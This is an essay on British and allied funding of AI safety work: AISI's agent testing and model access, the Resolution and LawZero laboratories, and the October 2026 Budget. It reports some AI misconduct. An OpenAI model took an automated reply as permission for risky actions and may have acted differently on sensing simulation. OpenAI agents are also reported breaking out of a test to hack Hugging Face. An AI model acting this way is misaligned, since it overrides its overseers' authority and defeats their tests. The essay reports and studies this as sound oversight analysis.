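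Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The model seems to have recognised that it needed permission and then accepted a very poor substitute. This should worry a company that relies on its AI agents to ask before doing anything risky.

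OpenAI had claimed that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's claims and AISI's findings could both be correct. OpenAI used its own tests, while AISI recreated situations like those in which models had recently misbehaved. AISI's figures also count only completed attacks, so a less capable model may score well partly because its attacks fail. But a customer who read only OpenAI's account would have had no reason to expect what AISI found, and this is probably the best argument for having an outside tester.

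The main weakness of the study is that Astra may have detected signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. It might have been more careful with real targets, or less. AISI concluded only that the behaviour it observed was possible outside a simulation. AISI also noted that its method starts from past incidents, so it may miss new kinds of failure.

### Public compute and small grants

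These tests need little computing. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so all 12 runs cost roughly $2,000, which would be a tiny fraction of AISI's budget. The larger expense is employing people who can build a convincing network and work out what the model did in it.

Public compute matters more when scientists train or alter models themselves. In September 2023 the government announced Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, as the country's AI Research Resource. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected it to be one of Europe's most powerful machines built for AI. Safety researchers could use such a machine for work like the study of biological training data, but it does not give them access to the inside of a closed model.

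The government has since planned a larger hardware scheme, worth £1.1 billion, which a minister described to the House of Lords. It includes up to £400 million to buy new types of chips (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). The scheme is meant to strengthen British hardware companies rather than support safety research, though safety researchers may benefit if some of the chips end up in public machines.

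AISI also runs smaller grant schemes. The Systemic Safety Grants, which opened in October 2024, offered up to £200,000 each for research on how society can cope with widespread use of AI. AISI announced 20 winners in April 2025, so the awards totalled at most £4 million. The Challenge Fund, for research on AI security, also offered up to £200,000 per grant. AISI has also offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities, and it paid the research group Epoch AI to ask AI researchers how soon AI might automate their own work.

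A grant of £200,000 might employ one researcher for two years after university overheads. That suits a well-defined question and lets AISI learn from people it would never hire. The Alignment Project's grants average £450,000, which suggests that AISI later decided to compromise less on grant size.

### Access by consent

AISI tests models under voluntary agreements with the major developers. It expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the equivalent American memorandums, which gave the American institute access to models before and after release but were not legally binding.

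The arrangement worked fairly well for about two years. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, then tested an upgraded version and OpenAI's o1 jointly with American testers. But on 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, although American testers had received it. In a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

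Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with Britain until American officials had tested them. ITPro asked the companies to confirm this but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra earlier, so the loss of access was partial.

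On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others. He credited weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, including a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland. When reporters asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

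Without access to company models, AISI could still test open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's permission. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that lost all its access could therefore still learn roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. It could not find out whether a particular closed model was likely to ignore its instructions, as AISI was able to do with Astra.

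Access to companies' models is only worthwhile if the companies act on the results. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2026) credited AISI with finding many vulnerabilities in the companies' models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* offers a more useful measure, the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. The experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

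Companies that received detailed reports of their weaknesses probably used them, and this improvement is consistent with that. But the companies also had their own reasons to improve, and the figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reports. AISI could help by publishing, some months after each test, which problems the company had fixed. A company that had fixed them would presumably welcome the publicity.

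### Would a legal power to test help?

Critics of the voluntary system argue that a tester who depends on a company's permission has little power. The company can decide which model to share, in what form and how long before release, and it can launch the model whatever the tester finds. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether the government was considering new legal requirements.

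Ministers answer this kind of criticism by pointing to trust. The minister in the Lords attributed AISI's early access to developers' respect for it. This argument has some merit. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but a company that resented the law might provide only the public version, with every safeguard on, and answer no questions. AISI has had much fuller cooperation. OpenAI switched off filters for it, and frontier companies let its experts attack the internal systems they use to monitor their own AI.

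AISI's dealings with OpenAI are some evidence that it can publish results that embarrass a company without losing access to its models. It published a finding that fit poorly with OpenAI's claims, and a little over two months later it was reporting tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

Anthropic had worked with AISI for more than two years, but that trust did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Close ties with companies also cause problems. Onwurah objected in her letter that Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post, which she called a clear conflict of interest. AISI was not involved, but the public will find it harder to believe that its testing is independent if senior officials also work for the companies whose models it tests.

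Trust and legal powers are partly compatible. Bank supervisors can demand documents, and they still talk to banks every day. Parliament could require developers to give AISI a model some weeks before selling it in Britain, and AISI could keep negotiating for anything more.

But such a law would not have solved the problem of September 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so a rule about sales to the British public might not have applied to it. If the White House told a company to withhold a model that British law required it to give AISI, the company would most likely delay the British launch. British businesses would then have to wait for tools that could help them find their own security flaws, while attackers elsewhere might already have something similar.

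A duty to report serious incidents looks more practical. Onwurah asked what reporting requirements existed and whether they were adequate. A company could comply with such a duty without handing over a model or revealing how it works, and the US government would have less reason to object. AISI's study of Astra started from incidents that the companies and AISI had chosen to disclose, so better reporting would also give AISI more to test.

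## Resolution and LawZero: what a laboratory for alignment research costs

AISI relies on the companies' cooperation and on a small number of senior researchers, several of whom left in 2026. In May Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, announced that he was leaving to start a non-profit laboratory for alignment research. He founded it with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's alignment team, and with Daniel Murfet and three others from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to AI safety. They first called the laboratory Sequent and later renamed it Resolution.

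Resolution has a grant of up to $160 million from a philanthropic foundation. The Canadian and German governments have promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal. Each sum is several times what the Alignment Project shared among 60 teams, so they give some idea of what large-scale alignment research costs outside a frontier company.

### Why Irving left

Irving said in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He called AISI his favourite job so far, urged experienced researchers to apply for his post, and agreed to stay on as an adviser. He also thought that government friction at AISI had in many ways fallen. His departure is therefore poor evidence that civil service pay or bureaucracy drives people out, though Holness-Tofts and Pfau may have had different reasons.

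Irving had also changed his mind about where safety research belongs. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he believed most of the technical work he cared about fitted better inside a company, and expected to spend his time advising on policy. He now calls this "a bad take". Some research does need a company's resources, for example to run reinforcement learning at full scale or to get unrestricted access to the internals of the newest models. But he thinks people at the companies come to see this research as the only important kind, and so try a fairly narrow range of strategies. The gaps that Delaney and colleagues found in the companies' published papers support his view.

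Irving told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that AISI had close ties to national security experts, policymakers and other governments that the companies lacked. Foreign officials listened more readily to research by independent groups when AISI presented it alongside its own. These advantages matter much more for testing dangerous models than for proving theorems about debate. Britain therefore probably lost less when the theorists left than it would have if the testers had left, although the theorists also ran the Alignment Project.

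Irving told Reed that many safety researchers should leave the companies for governments or non-profits, because an extra researcher adds less where there are already many. This is a good argument, but it also suggests that his departure will be a greater loss to AISI than it would have been to a company.

British public money indirectly helped Resolution get started. AISI employed three of the seven founders, and Murfet has one of ARIA's opportunity seeds. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, though some staff will work from London. If it publishes openly, as it intends to, British researchers can still use the results. People who could both advise ministers and judge a complexity theorist's proposal will be harder to replace.

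### Resolution's research plan

Irving thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within two or three years, though he accepts that it could take 10 to 20. He describes the companies' plans for it as a mixture of training models to have good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching them closely. He thinks this might work, but he worries that all the evidence comes from models still worse than people in important respects, and that behaviour may change once they are better.

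Irving gives an example from about 2022, when he worked on a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it on poetry, it still answered factual questions properly but would write racist poems. The team could notice this and try again, whereas a serious failure in a superintelligent system might not leave time for a second attempt. One old chatbot is weak evidence about future systems, and Irving concedes that better models may generalise better, but he doesn't want to depend on it.

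Resolution wants to find reasons for confidence before anyone trains such a system. It says in its launch post that it knows of no single approach likely to succeed, so it will try several and let them fill each other's gaps. For example, Timaeus studies how a network's behaviour develops during training. This might show when intervening has the most effect, but not what behaviour the developers should aim for. Debate could help with that, and researchers might use learning theory to predict whether training will lead the models to debate honestly.

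Another line of work, on "heuristic arguments", uses a model's internal mechanisms to work out what knowledge it contains and to estimate how likely rare failures are. It has produced conjectures that complexity theorists might be able to settle. Resolution expects people working on such different subjects to help each other more if they share a building. If they worked at separate organisations and exchanged ideas every six months, they would have only four to six exchanges before Irving's earliest dates for superintelligence.

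Resolution plans to prove asymptotic guarantees, the type that AISI's alignment team favoured, under simplifying assumptions about training, so the theorems will not prove that a real chatbot is safe. It then hopes to bring real training closer to those assumptions, but nobody knows how close is close enough, which is also true of the Alignment Project's agenda. Resolution would also count a convincing obstacle as a useful result, since it could lead developers to abandon a dangerous method or slow down.

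The newer part of the plan is to have AI agents propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run experiments and write proofs, while people decide which questions are worth asking. Irving thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate because a mathematical argument gives an agent a way to check its work. Resolution cites the recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry as a sign that frontier models can now do real mathematics.

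Combining proofs with experiments gives researchers two chances to reject a bad idea. Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are sound, and experiments pass all 10 along with a tenth of the 990 bad ones. That leaves 109 ideas, about 9 per cent of them sound. If attempts at proofs then pass all the sound ideas and a tenth of the remaining bad ones, about 20 ideas are left, and half of them are sound.

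The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the same model designs the experiment and writes the definitions for the proof, both checks could miss the same misunderstanding. Resolution plans to have models from different families check each other, which should help a little, though they are trained on much of the same text.

Resolution says it is not confident that automating alignment research will work in time, even if the models are not deliberately deceiving anyone, and cites a paper by Bowkis and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Current models are worse than the best researchers at judging which theorems and experiments matter, and mistakes of judgement are harder to catch than mistakes of arithmetic. Much of the early work will be ordinary engineering, such as writing better instructions for coding agents.

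### What $160 million buys

The money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It has committed $108 million, which includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The grant is up to 13 times Transformer's estimate of what Coefficient Giving gave to technical alignment and oversight in one year.

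Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project made its first announcement about five months after applications closed, but it had to compare more than 800 of them, most presumably from people its staff had never met. A funder can move much faster when it already knows the applicant and has no competition to run, but it also relies more on its own judgement.

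Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If it had 60, and each cost $600,000 a year including office space and compute, it would spend $36 million a year, and the money firmly committed to it would last three years. If automation doubled the cost per person, the money would last 18 months. Resolution hopes eventually to raise at least ten times its original target of $100–150 million, which makes more sense if it will spend heavily on AI agents.

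The firm part of the grant would pay for about 180 more projects at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000. Resolution argues that putting the money in one place lets its teams share engineers, security and ideas. The case for many small grants is that they bring in economists and mathematicians who would never move to Berkeley, and that a mistake about which subjects matter does less damage. Resolution tries to get some of this variety by giving its research directors considerable freedom, although they all report to Irving.

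Resolution is also unlikely to enlarge the field much at first. It wants experienced researchers and does not currently plan to train beginners, which it admits could make things harder for other laboratories and for younger people. If it hires someone who was already doing good alignment work at AISI, the field gains only the extra work that person can do with better colleagues and more compute.

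Depending on one funder is another weakness. FAR.AI, a smaller non-profit laboratory, spread this risk by obtaining commitments from several foundations and other bodies in 2025, including a fund that the frontier companies' industry association supports, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a technical governance team, and run fellowships and workshops. Public money might be most useful to Resolution as a second source of income, so that it would not have to close if one foundation withdrew its support.

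### LawZero and Scientist AI

LawZero began inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and became a separate non-profit corporation in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). It launched publicly that June with about US$30 million from donors. By August it had raised more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

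Bengio wants to replace the usual design of an advanced AI system. A typical chatbot learns to imitate human writing, and further training rewards it for pleasing people or finishing tasks. He worries that a system trained this way may acquire its own goals and deceive people to protect those goals. His alternative, Scientist AI, is supposed to explain the data it receives and judge which explanations are likely, without trying to bring about any outcome. LawZero (2025) describes this as moving "beyond human imitation". The system would also have no memory, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*.

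Scientist AI could supervise ordinary AI agents. If a company's agent proposed deleting some old customer records, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was above a limit. This resembles the gatekeeper in the first design of Safeguarded AI, but uses an estimate instead of a certificate. It could therefore deal with messier situations, but its guarantee would be weaker. LawZero also hopes that Scientist AI will speed up scientific discoveries. Its grant from the Alignment Project pays for work on two parts of the system.

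The design has an obvious weakness, because anyone can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by asking which step would best achieve some goal, carrying out the step, and asking again. The commercial reasons for doing so would be strong. LawZero can decline to build such an agent, but to stop others it would need to control who uses the system or make the system refuse such questions.

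The supervisor must also understand what the agent is planning. If the agent is much more capable, it may find a harmful plan that looks harmless to Scientist AI. So LawZero probably has to keep up with the frontier companies in at least some kinds of reasoning, which is expensive. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that Scientist AI works purely on the basis of facts. That is the aim, but the system will learn from human writing, which contains many mistakes.

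### What Canada and Germany pay for

LawZero (2026) announced the government funding on 16 September at ALL IN, a conference in Montreal. Canada is providing C$150 million and Germany €100 million (a little over C$160 million), according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Together, these sums slightly exceed the announced C$300 million, which LawZero describes as a maximum, so it may receive less.

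Canada gets a dedicated domestic computing centre, which the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C will build, and Germany gets an office in Berlin. Ministers from both countries also talked about "sovereignty", by which they meant the ability to develop advanced AI at home. LawZero's announcement does not mention shares, royalties or a right for the two governments to use the results.

These terms matter because a successful Scientist AI would be valuable. The Alignment Project requires a free licence that it can pass on, and ARIA requires its Scaling Trust tooling teams to release their software. Canada and Germany may have negotiated something similar. If they have not, they will mainly have bought local research jobs and computing capacity, and will depend on a non-profit choosing to share its inventions.

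The funding also makes LawZero more dependent on governments. It chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from market and government pressure, according to the technology news site BetaKit. The newly promised money is about six times the total it had raised by August 2025. Ministers who pay for national AI capacity will want visible results, and may lose patience if the research finds reasons to delay. But LawZero has an independent board and other donors, including the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving and the chip company Nvidia.

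Less than ten months after ARIA cancelled its £18 million award for a new non-profit, Canada and Germany promised about nine times as much to LawZero, a laboratory led by the scientist who advised on that award. The decisions conflict less than they seem to. ARIA feared paying for skills that the companies would develop anyway, but LawZero is working on a system without goals, and the companies show little sign of giving up agents for one. LawZero still faces the same difficulty as the non-profit in keeping up with the companies.

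### The budgets side by side

The table converts foreign sums at £1 to $1.33 and C$1.82. The last row shows planned 2026 capital spending by Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026).

| Programme or company | Announced sum | In pounds | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | £59m | Four years |
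| Alignment Project | £27m | £27m | Grants mostly last up to two years |
| Resolution | $108m firm, $52m conditional | £81m firm, £39m conditional | No end date announced |
| LawZero | Up to C$300m | Up to £165m | No end date announced |
| Alphabet's capital spending | $195–205bn | £147–154bn | One year |

The first four rows add up to about £370 million at most. Alphabet plans to spend more than that every day.

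This comparison exaggerates the companies' advantage in safety research. Alphabet's money pays for data centres that also run its search engine and serve its cloud customers, and very little of it goes to safety. Frontier companies do not publish safety budgets comparable with the figures above, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google DeepMind spends more on alignment than Resolution does. Even a company willing to publish such a budget would struggle to calculate it, because much safety work also improves the product.

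### Chips

The difference in compute is easier to picture. Suppose a recent AI chip rents for £3 an hour. Running it for a year, or 8,760 hours, costs £26,280. The Alignment Project's whole £27 million would therefore rent

£27,000,000 ÷ £26,280 ≈ 1,030 chips

and leave nothing for researchers. At half the price it would rent about 2,050.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts xAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. If each chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, that is enough power for about 473,000 chips. That is 460 times as many as £27 million would rent for a year at £3 per chip per hour. At the same rate, £27 million would rent all of Colossus 2 for 19 hours.

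LawZero is closer to the Alignment Project than to xAI on this measure. If it spent half its government money on chips over three years at the same price, it would have about 1,050. That is plenty for serious experiments, but not for training a model from scratch to compete with the newest ones. LawZero might do better to start from an open-weight model and change how it reasons, although it would then have to remove any unwanted behaviour the model had already learned.

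### Pay

Public bodies and non-profits are at a disadvantage in hiring because they cannot offer equity. Resolution pays well above what universities and non-profits usually pay, but says it will not match the equity that frontier companies give their staff. AISI cannot offer equity either, and a minister would find it harder than a foundation to defend very high salaries for a few scientists.

Resolution could afford higher salaries. Paying 60 researchers an extra £100,000 each would cost £6 million a year, or about 7 per cent of its firm money. The same supplement would use up the Alignment Project's entire £27 million in four and a half years.

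Resolution expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring many new donations to AI safety. The listing would also make it easier for Anthropic's employees to sell their shares, which would make equity more attractive to the people Resolution and AISI want to hire. Independent laboratories could find themselves with more money and fewer candidates. Irving and his colleagues already describe a shortage of experienced people as one obstacle to spending money well. When experienced people are scarce, an extra £10 million may do less if spent on salaries than on training new researchers.

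### What different kinds of safety research need

Until recently, a theorist working on alignment needed only a salary, some colleagues and a computer. Most of the Safeguarded AI theory projects and the Alignment Project's work on debate still need only these. A small public grant can pay for a complete project of this kind, and the results do not depend on a company's permission.

Evaluators mostly need access to models, since AISI's tests use little computing but depend on the companies' consent. Resolution expects companies to demand strong security before they share their newest models, and thinks a large laboratory can spread the cost of that security over many projects. It also warns that others besides the company may have a say in who gets access, as AISI discovered when the White House intervened in September 2026.

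Research on control, or limiting the harm a badly behaved model can do, needs less access than one might expect. When AISI began this work, no developer had such safeguards in place, so its researchers invented some and tried to defeat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced systems that monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, though they may well have done so without AISI's work.

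Large training runs are the hardest part of alignment research for a public funder to pay for. To find out whether a new training method still works on the most capable models, a researcher has to train one of them, and only a frontier company can do this routinely. Public machines such as Isambard-AI are suitable for smaller versions of these experiments. Resolution has ruled out large training runs and will run small and medium-sized experiments alongside its theoretical work.

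This is sensible only if researchers can learn something about much larger systems from small experiments. Irving argues that experiments on today's best models have a similar limitation, since those models are not superintelligent either. Researchers can recreate part of the problem on a small scale, for example by having a weak model judge an argument between two stronger ones. The judge must be weaker than the debaters, but none of the models has to be at the frontier. If the danger appears only above a certain level of ability, however, a small experiment will miss it, and a company's larger experiment may miss it too.

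### Whether automation widens the companies' lead

Automation could make theory, the cheapest kind of safety research, much more expensive. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from agents that use very large numbers of tokens, which it must buy from companies that can run the same agents at cost. A mathematician with a £200,000 grant could then be at a disadvantage even in pure theory.

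The size of Resolution's disadvantage depends on whether research is limited more by computing or by human judgement. A company with hundreds of times as many chips would be far ahead if more computing reliably produced more good research. But if the limit is the number of people who can tell a good question from a bad one, most of those chips would add little, and Resolution could compete by hiring a few dozen excellent theorists. Going by Resolution's own account of what models still lack, human judgement seems to be the tighter limit in 2026. Irving expects machines to acquire that judgement too, and when they do, the advantage will go to whoever has the most chips.

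The companies also get new models first. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every four months or so. If the same were true of research tasks, a laboratory that received each model six months late would have agents that could handle tasks only a little over a third as long as the companies' agents could. Early access may help an independent laboratory that relies on automation more than a larger grant would.

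The companies' lead matters less if they do not use it. Irving complains that they neglect theory, and cheaper research will not by itself change their priorities. Resolution could find a method on its smaller budget and publish it, and the companies could apply it with their larger ones. This would be a good outcome even though it would leave them further ahead.

It becomes a problem if a company's agents do nearly all the research on whether that company's own models are safe. An outsider can easily check a formal proof, but repeating 1,000 experiments on an unreleased model takes compute and the company's permission. When public funders negotiate access, they could therefore ask companies to give outside alignment researchers early use of new models and enough tokens to repeat the experiments the companies rely on most. AISI already negotiates early access for its own testers, so it would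 be the natural body to make these requests.

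## The October 2026 Budget and the place of safety in national AI strategy

On 24 October 2026, four days before his first Budget, Chancellor John Healey announced another £120 million for AISI. The money is part of a larger package that also funds defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, investment in British AI companies, and projects to help councils and businesses use AI. Research on making AI systems themselves safe gets a small and unspecified share.

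### What Healey announced

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four main security measures:

- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, made up of £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures
- £120 million for AISI, to pay for testing, research and technical standards
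- £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks, including a £25 million fund for British companies

The Budget added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The Budget also included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences. It is unclear whether that sum includes the £130 million for the NERV Centre and the Cyber Shield.

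HM Treasury's announcement gave a time period for only one sum, £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's effects on the economy, so the other figures are hard to interpret. Before its break-up, DSIT had planned to give AISI £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. If AISI receives the new £120 million evenly over the last three of those years, its annual budget will rise by two-thirds, to £100 million. If it receives the money over two years, its budget will double and then fall back. AISI would find it easier to hire senior scientists with the three-year funding.

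Either way, AISI is large for a body of its kind. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That ratio matches the £60 million AISI had before the increase.

Published totals for the package differ. The sums in HM Treasury's announcement add up to £621 million, which ITPro reported as over £600 million. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, puts the total at over £700 million. Its list includes a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund for work across government, which HM Treasury had not announced on 24 October, and £80 million, instead of £60 million, for a scheme that buys research from British companies. Those two differences explain the whole gap. Adding the Agentic Security Unit, which techUK left out, brings the total to £741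 million.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* later gave another figure, saying the Budget had put "another £500 million" into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This evidently excludes the money for companies and for encouraging the use of AI, but Downing Street did not list what it had counted.

Neither HM Treasury's list nor techUK's includes new money for ARIA. The agency's current settlement dates from the June 2025 Spending Review, as Pinsent Masons reported at the time, and so does AISI's £240 million. ARIA's settlement runs until 2029, so it has not lost funding. But Healey gave the new security money to bodies with specific tasks and none to ARIA, which Parliament set up to choose its own work.

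### How little is for safety research

The table sorts the £741 million by purpose. It leaves out the £154 million for cyber defences because some of that may already be in the table. It also leaves out a new cyber security training centre in Manchester, for which HM Treasury gave no cost.

| Purpose | Measures | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI systems and research on their safety | AISI | £120m | 16% |
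| Responding to AI agents that get out of control | National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | 5% |
| Defence against biological and cyber threats | Biosecurity Initiative, NERV Centre, Cyber Shield | £295m | 40% |
| British AI companies and chip design | Sovereign AI Fund, procurement scheme, chip design academy | £158m | 21% |
| Wider use of AI, and its economic effects | Pathfinder Fund, local partnerships, AI Economics Institute, Challenge Prize | £128m | 17% |

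Only the money in the first row can fund research on alignment and control, although the procurement scheme might buy a little. The government has not said how AISI will divide its £120 million between testing, standards and research. If AISI spent a quarter of it on alignment and control, that would be £30 million, which is about 4 per cent of the package and slightly more than the whole first round of the Alignment Project.

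There are decent reasons to spend more on defence. Much of this money would be useful even if AI progress stopped. Better pathogen monitoring, for instance, also helps detect natural outbreaks. Some evidence also supports the cyber measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes internal events at which officials used frontier AI to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, which the government then fixed. A central monitoring service had already helped cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight.

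Alignment research is also harder to expand quickly, because there are few experienced researchers and AISI has just lost several of them. However, paying for every proposal that the Alignment Project shortlisted but did not fund would have cost less than half as much as the Agentic Security Unit. The shortage of researchers therefore doesn't fully explain why alignment got so little money.

techUK noticed another gap. The government has a roadmap for "third-party assurance", in which independent firms check whether AI products are safe and reliable, but the Budget gave it no dedicated funding. techUK is helping to deliver the roadmap, so it has an interest in the matter. Still, a government that wants businesses to trust AI has good reason to pay for a system of independent checks.

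### Safety as a way to encourage adoption

The mix of spending reflects a strategy that began before Healey became chancellor. The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, in January 2025. The plan recommended continued support for AISI, but most of its recommendations were about compute, data, skills and getting more organisations to use AI. It treated safety largely as a way to make people willing to use the technology.

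The June 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion to carry out the plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AISI's £240 million was 12 per cent of this. The rest included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies, and money to increase the capacity of the public AI Research Resource twentyfold.

HM Treasury made the same argument for the security measures in 2026, saying they would give investors confidence and help drive adoption. Jordan Cummins of the Confederation of British Industry agreed in The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* that firms will adopt AI faster when they are confident it is safe. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the economic case more strongly in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), arguing that people will not use AI widely unless they trust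 it. The committee calculated from international productivity estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and it hopes for an export industry in AI assurance.

Encouraging adoption is a good reason to test the products that businesses buy today, but a much weaker reason to fund alignment research, most of which concerns more capable systems. A bank may reject a chatbot that gives customers bad advice, but is unlikely to reject one because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. A government that values safety mainly for the sake of adoption will therefore tend to neglect the research that matters most if AI becomes much more powerful. It may also lose interest in safety once the public trusts AI, whether or not that trust is justified.

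### Security as sovereignty

The other part of the strategy is to make Britain less dependent on foreign technology. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, linked security with sovereignty in a speech in April 2026. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports a speech on 12 October in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that if the British state cannot control the technologies the country relies on, neither can the people it represents. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* quotes him as saying that the real political choice is whether to be passive about AI or to shape it in the public interest.

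The government has put more money into this aim than into AISI, which should have about £360 million between 2026 and 2030 if it receives all the new money in that time. The UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices* announced the Sovereign AI Fund's initial £500 million and promised £2 billion for quantum computing. Up to £750 million will go to a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Healey's Budget gave Sovereign AI another £140 million: £60 million for investment, with a new focus on robotics and industrial AI, and £80 million for the procurement scheme.

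These sums are far too small to create a British competitor to OpenAI. techUK welcomed the new money but called it modest by global standards, and thought the procurement contracts might be the more useful part. A start-up that sells monitoring software to the NHS earns revenue and a reference it can show other customers, and the NHS gets a supplier that a foreign government cannot easily cut off.

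The shadow AI minister, Ben Spencer, dismissed the whole package as a "shopping list of projects" without a strategy. That seems unfair, because encouraging adoption and reducing dependence are both recognisable aims. But they conflict. The quickest way to spread AI through hospitals and councils is to buy American models, which makes the country more dependent on them.

### £200 million in model credits

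The AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on American companies from the start. Arab48's *بريطانيا تنشئ مختبرًا للأمن البيولوجي بدعم من "أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك"* (2026) reports that OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, and trusted access to advanced models relevant to biology. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. The lab, which will be an independent non-profit, will also work with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to the life sciences.

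The lab will use these models to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the discovery and testing of vaccines and treatments. Paul, in *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, adds the credits to the government's £100 million, but a pound of credit is worth less than a pound of cash because the lab cannot use credits to pay virologists or buy freezers.

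The credits also cost the companies less than their face value. If, for example, OpenAI spends 40p on computing to supply £1 worth of use, £100 million of credits will cost it £40 million if the lab uses them all. The lab may well struggle to do so, since £200 million would pay for about 1.6 million runs of AISI's hardest hacking test. Some biological work will need far more computing, but the lab will also need people to examine the results and laboratories to check them.

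The lab will depend on particular models because its scientists will build software and procedures around them. When the credits run out, the lab will have to pay the full price or adapt its work to something else. It may also have to repeat its checks whenever a company withdraws an old model. A company or the White House could also restrict access, as both did in September 2026 when AISI wanted to test new models, and this would be especially harmful during a pandemic.

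The credits could also make ministers more reluctant to regulate. Even without any threat from OpenAI, a minister deciding whether to block the release of a dangerous OpenAI model would know that the country's defence against pandemics relied partly on the company's goodwill. AISI also relies on the companies, but it can at least publish unfavourable results, whereas the lab will be a customer that pays nothing.

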